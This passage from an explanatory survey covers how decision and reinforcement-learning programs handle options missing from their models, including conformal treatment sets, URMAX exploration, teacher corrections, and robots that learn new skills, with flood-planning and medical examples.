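Valid ranges are hard to get, so the researchers also developed a *conformal* method that doesn't need them. They divide past cases into three groups. They train one program on the first group to guess each patient's best treatment, and another on the second group to estimate how far each treatment falls short of its best rival. They calculate this shortfall for the guessed treatments in the third group and set a cutoff that 90% of them meet. A new patient's set contains every treatment whose estimated shortfall is within the cutoff. Since the guesses may be wrong, the researchers can replace some of them with random treatments, which loosens the cutoff and usually makes the sets larger.

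A treatment that is better than all the others has a negative shortfall. If the cutoff is also negative, the set is empty for any patient for whom no treatment is clearly best. An empty set means only that the listed treatments are close together, though a doctor might read it as "none of these". Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues treat an empty set as equivalent to returning the whole list.

Larger sets do help when treatments are tied. In one simulation with four treatments, two were equally good for a large group of patients, so a program limited to one answer could not report both. The greatest lower bound method returned exactly those two for 81% of these patients when it used a suitable statistical model, but for only 31% when it used a different one.

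The researchers also used the records of 32,480 accident victims to study when doctors should give a massive blood transfusion. Their preferred program deferred on 15% of 6,679 test patients, or about 1,000 people. For those patients, it gives the doctor both answers, to transfuse or not to transfuse. Neither answer includes operating to stop the bleeding, although a trauma surgeon would already know of that option.

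When a program defers to a person, that person may think of an option the model omitted. But these programs defer when the listed options are nearly tied or poorly estimated. If one listed option clearly beats the others, they don't defer, even if an unlisted option would be better.

### Why a missing action rarely raises an alarm

Some programs can detect that a situation doesn't fit their model. *Novelty detection* flags inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Open-set recognition* lets a program that sorts things into categories reject inputs that belong to none of them. For example, a program that has learned ten kinds of bird should label a photograph of an eleventh "none of these". A simple version measures the distance from a new case to the nearest known one and raises an alarm if it is too large. Engineers can easily program such an alarm for a river gauge that reads 9 meters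 when the highest level in the flood records is 6.

A program that detects an unfamiliar state still has to choose an action. Zhu and colleagues' learner, which discovers states missing from its model, takes the action with the highest average value across the states already in the model. In a new kind of flood, a program like this would pick the levee height that had done best on average in the kinds of flood it already modeled.

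A missing action doesn't usually produce an unfamiliar input. Two towns could have identical rivers, flood records and levees, even though relocation would be cheap in one and ruinous in the other. If nobody has tried relocation in either town, the flood software receives the same data from both, so any alarm based on those data, however sophisticated, must go off in both or in neither.

Sometimes there are signs that a model is missing an option. If several families had already moved uphill on their own, flood damage would be lower than forecast, and a careful engineer might ask why. A program with a definite goal also gets a signal when none of its plans can reach that goal. Without such signs, the program has to search for new actions, or someone has to tell it about them.

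### How URMAX searches

Halpern and colleagues proved that no search can be guaranteed to succeed if the chance of discovery shrinks too fast. Their algorithm for the remaining cases, URMAX, extends RMAX, an earlier algorithm for learners that know all their actions. Both algorithms assume that anything the learner hasn't tested enough earns the highest possible reward, which encourages testing.

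```
1. Guess the number of states (N), the number of actions, the highest
   reward, and how long a good plan takes to pay off.
2. Assume that every untested action, including "explore", earns the
   highest reward.
3. Work out the best plan under these assumptions and follow it.
4. After K1 tries of an action in a state, replace the assumption with
   the observed results.
5. After K0 tries of "explore" in a state, treat that state as finished
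   and stop exploring there.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until nothing is left to test.
7. Use the resulting plan for a long time, then raise every guess by 1
   and start again.
```

If the learner finds more states, more actions or a higher reward than it guessed, it abandons the round and starts again with higher guesses.

K0 is the smallest number of attempts for which

```
D(1,1) + D(1,2) + ... + D(1,K0) >= ln(4N / δ)
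```

where D(1,t) is the chance that attempt t succeeds when one action is missing, and δ is the chance of failure the designers will accept. With ten states and a δ of 5%, the right-hand side is about 6.7. If every attempt has a 10% chance of success, K0 is 67. If the chance falls as 1/(t+1), K0 is about 1,220. Either way, if a state still has an undiscovered action, the chance that K0 attempts find nothing is at most 1 in 800.

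So the designers need to know D before they start, and the learner must be able to repeat its experiments and survive the bad ones. With ten states, rewards between 0 and 1, a plan that yields its reward in one step and a margin of 0.1, the formula for K1 gives 64 million tries of each action in each state. A practical program would use far fewer and lose the guarantee. A town that rebuilds its levee once in a generation could use a method like this only in a simulation.

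### Learning from an expert's corrections

Innes and Lascarides replaced the random search with a teacher. The teacher steps in only if some time has passed since the last correction, the learner is doing badly, and a better action was available. It then names the better action, for instance by telling the learner to take an umbrella instead of a sun hat when it rains. If taking an umbrella is new to the learner, the learner adds it to its set of actions.

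The program detects missing state variables through contradictions. In the region where some districts flood from rain and others from the river, an expert might advise after one flood that drains would have been better than walls, and after another that walls would have been better than drains. The program has no variable for the type of flooding, so the two districts look identical and the advice seems to conflict. It then prompts the expert to name a feature that differed. It also requests a new variable when situations that look identical bring different rewards.

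After such a discovery, the program discards its old counts but keeps the relative probabilities estimated from them, much as in reverse Bayesianism. It has no comparable way to detect a missing action and learns of one only when the teacher mentions it.

Innes and Lascarides tested the program on two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot had to buy coffee and take it to its owner, preferably without getting wet. The program started with one of the task's four actions and one of its six variables. The second was a factory task with 14 actions and 14 variables, and the program started with four of the actions and one of the variables. In both tasks, it learned to perform almost as well as possible, and it learned faster than a version that started over after every discovery.

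A more tolerant teacher usually never mentioned the umbrella to the coffee robot, because the robot was doing well enough without it. A consultant who speaks up only about serious mistakes might likewise never mention a better option to a town whose levee is adequate.

The simulated teacher also knew the whole problem and was never wrong. This method can add an option to a program when a person already has it in mind, which would suit the night nurse, but it can't produce an option the teacher hasn't thought of.

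### Where to ask for an idea

People have limited patience for questions, so it matters where a program asks for help. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Where to Add Actions in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a score for choosing the state in which a person should add the next action:

```
score = (highest possible value - value with present actions)
        / (number of present actions + 2)
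```

The numerator is the room for improvement. Dividing by the number of actions plus two accounts for the falling chance that one more idea will beat all the existing ones. Suppose the highest possible value is 10 in every district. One district gets 6 from its best measure and has two measures listed, so it scores (10 − 6)/(2 + 2), or 1. Another gets only 4 from its best measure and has ten listed, so it scores (10 − 4)/(10 + 2), or 0.5. The program asks about the first district, although the second is worse off, because ten ideas have already failed to help much in the second. It also rates little-tested actions optimistically, so that people don't waste time replacing something that might work.

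Mandel and colleagues tried this on three standard simulated problems, one with more than a million possible actions. Asking for suggestions where the score was highest generally worked better than asking in random places. In one test, most suggestions were poor but a few were excellent. Adding them harmed the performance of a program that picked actions at random, but a program that learned which actions worked did very well because of the excellent ones. This supports collecting suggestions freely, provided someone can test them easily before relying on them.

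The "experts" in these tests were also programs, which mostly picked actions at random. They always had a suggestion, whereas a tired nurse may not have one. *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a program that proposes additions to its own state description, and it also leaves tests with real people to future work.

### Planners that revise their own actions

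Much of the recent work is in robotics, where a failed task provides the signal that the flood model lacks. If a robot has to fetch a hammer and can't, something in its plan or its list of actions is wrong. (A robot with a clumsy plan that works gets no such signal, and neither does a council whose levee holds.)

The smallest repairs correct the definitions of existing actions without adding new ones. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), language models add or remove actions' preconditions and effects. The repaired definitions must allow every listed working plan and block every listed faulty plan at the right step. If someone supplied a working plan in which the farmer closes the floodgate without a crew, a repair could remove the crew from the preconditions for closing the gate, but it couldn't add "telephone the farmer" as an action.

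*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) uses repeated failures to prompt a language model for up to two new skills at a time. Each new skill may use only the movements and skills already listed. The method can therefore combine existing steps into a surprising plan but cannot add a new step, as is also true of Ossorio and Schneider's planning aids.

In *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025) describe a robot that explores when an action is missing or stops having its expected effect. The robot gets a bonus for reaching situations it predicts badly. It records each change as a possible new action with preconditions and effects, then makes trial plans from these to decide what to practice. In their example, a robot can't reach a table because a door is shut. By trying again, it finds that the door must be open and corrects the action. But the method reuses a fixed set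 of descriptions, so the robot's vocabulary must already include whether the door is open.

*Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) also removed this restriction. Suppose a robot fails to pick up a hammer in a closed drawer. It learns to pull the drawer through trial and error in simulation. It then compares many situations before and after pulling, including some where the drawer is open but empty, and forms a new state variable for "the drawer is open". It makes this a precondition for picking things up. The next time it needs something from a drawer, it opens the drawer first instead of failing and recovering.

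Across four simulated settings, this robot succeeded on 70% of tasks with unfamiliar combinations of objects. People helped it considerably by choosing training tasks that would make it fail, and the method assumes that the robot can detect a failure and identify the object responsible. *META-Robot* (2026) similarly adds new descriptions only when the existing ones don't fit, and only after validating them.

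*InSight* (Wang, Osterberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which works with images as well as text, to break a new task into movements and flag any that the robot hasn't learned. To pour beans from a bottle, a robot trained only to pick things up and put them down needed to learn "tilt forward" and "tilt back upright". The model proposed how far to tilt and in which direction, the robot tried it, and successful attempts became training data. After training, the robot poured successfully in 24 of 25 tests and twisted a bottle cap in 23 of 25. It also completed a combined task that nobody had shown it how to do in 20 of 25.

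These robots add to the list of actions that their planners use, but they build each new action from motor commands they already had. In the system by Wang and colleagues, a new action can only be a shift or a turn along a single axis. Relying on existing commands is a mild restriction for a robot arm, because those commands cover almost everything it can physically do. A flood model has no comparable set of basic actions, because no combination of levee heights amounts to buying a house.

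### Tests outside simulation

| Method | What it can add | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues | Nothing | Simulated data and past medical records |
| Innes and Lascarides | Actions and state variables | Simulated tasks with a simulated teacher |
| Mandel and colleagues | Actions | Simulated tasks with simulated experts |
| Lorang and colleagues | Actions | A simulated robot |
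| Li and colleagues | Actions and state variables | Simulated robots, and a real arm after training in simulation |
| Wang and colleagues | Actions | Simulated robots, and a real arm that also learned by trying |

Li and colleagues used a real robot arm, which had to fit toy bricks into a tower when one brick was stuck in the corner of a box. In the table, only the medical records come from decisions about people's treatment, and the method applied to them adds no options. The robot results are encouraging, but a robot can find out within seconds whether it has poured the beans, while a town may wait twenty years for a flood to test its decision.

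*Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a robot that improves with a fixed set of skills, which people still have to specify and teach first. The paper leaves for future work the use of repeated failures to choose the next skill.

### What a new action costs

When a new action becomes available, there is no data on it, and many programs have no way to represent it. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) explains that the usual design is tied to a fixed number of actions, so it isn't clear how to adapt it when another is added. The paper describes a remedy in which one part of the program chooses a general kind of action and another part matches that choice to the actions available.

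A new action's written description can provide a starting point for how likely a model is to choose it. In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025), a language model is initially about as likely to pick a new action as it would have been to write the action's description. For relocation, that likelihood would reflect how people write about moving house and provide no evidence about whether relocation would work on this river.

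Somebody therefore has to try the action. The robot built by Wang and colleagues needed 31 attempts, over about 85 minutes, to collect 20 good examples of pouring. Eleven failures are acceptable when the worst outcome is beans spilled on a table, but not when a hospital is trying a new dose. *ReF-HIL* (2026) limits this danger by learning a "fence" around the actions that people have demonstrated or used to correct the robot. The method lets the program improve freely inside the fence and constrains what it learns outside. As with the ventilator settings, this makes learning safer but untried options harder to reach.

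Wang and colleagues suggest testing new movements in a simulation first, especially where safety is critical. But a simulation has its own ontology, and if that leaves out rainwater backing up behind a closed floodgate, no number of trials will show that the streets would flood.

Extra actions also slow down learning. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Where to Intervene*, gave a program 54 controls, only four of which had any effect. The program got less reward with all 54 than when their method disabled the controls that seemed irrelevant, which let it do about as well as a program given only the right four. A system that keeps adding actions will probably also need a way to remove them.

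Finally, adding an action can invalidate what designers have already checked. Li and colleagues found that a new skill can put a robot in situations where its old state variables are inaccurate. For instance, pushing a block might nudge a drawer, causing the robot to misjudge whether the drawer is open. In a block-stacking test, they added new skills without retuning the old variables. The success rate was 28% on the latest training tasks, compared with 67% with retuning, and 47% on unfamiliar versions, compared with 84%. On the earlier tasks, the rate was 76% with or without retuning, so a designer who reran only the old tests would have missed the problem.

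The same could happen if a hospital added antibiotics to the AI Clinician's options, because its estimates for fluids and vasopressors come from patients whose doctors chose the antibiotics themselves.
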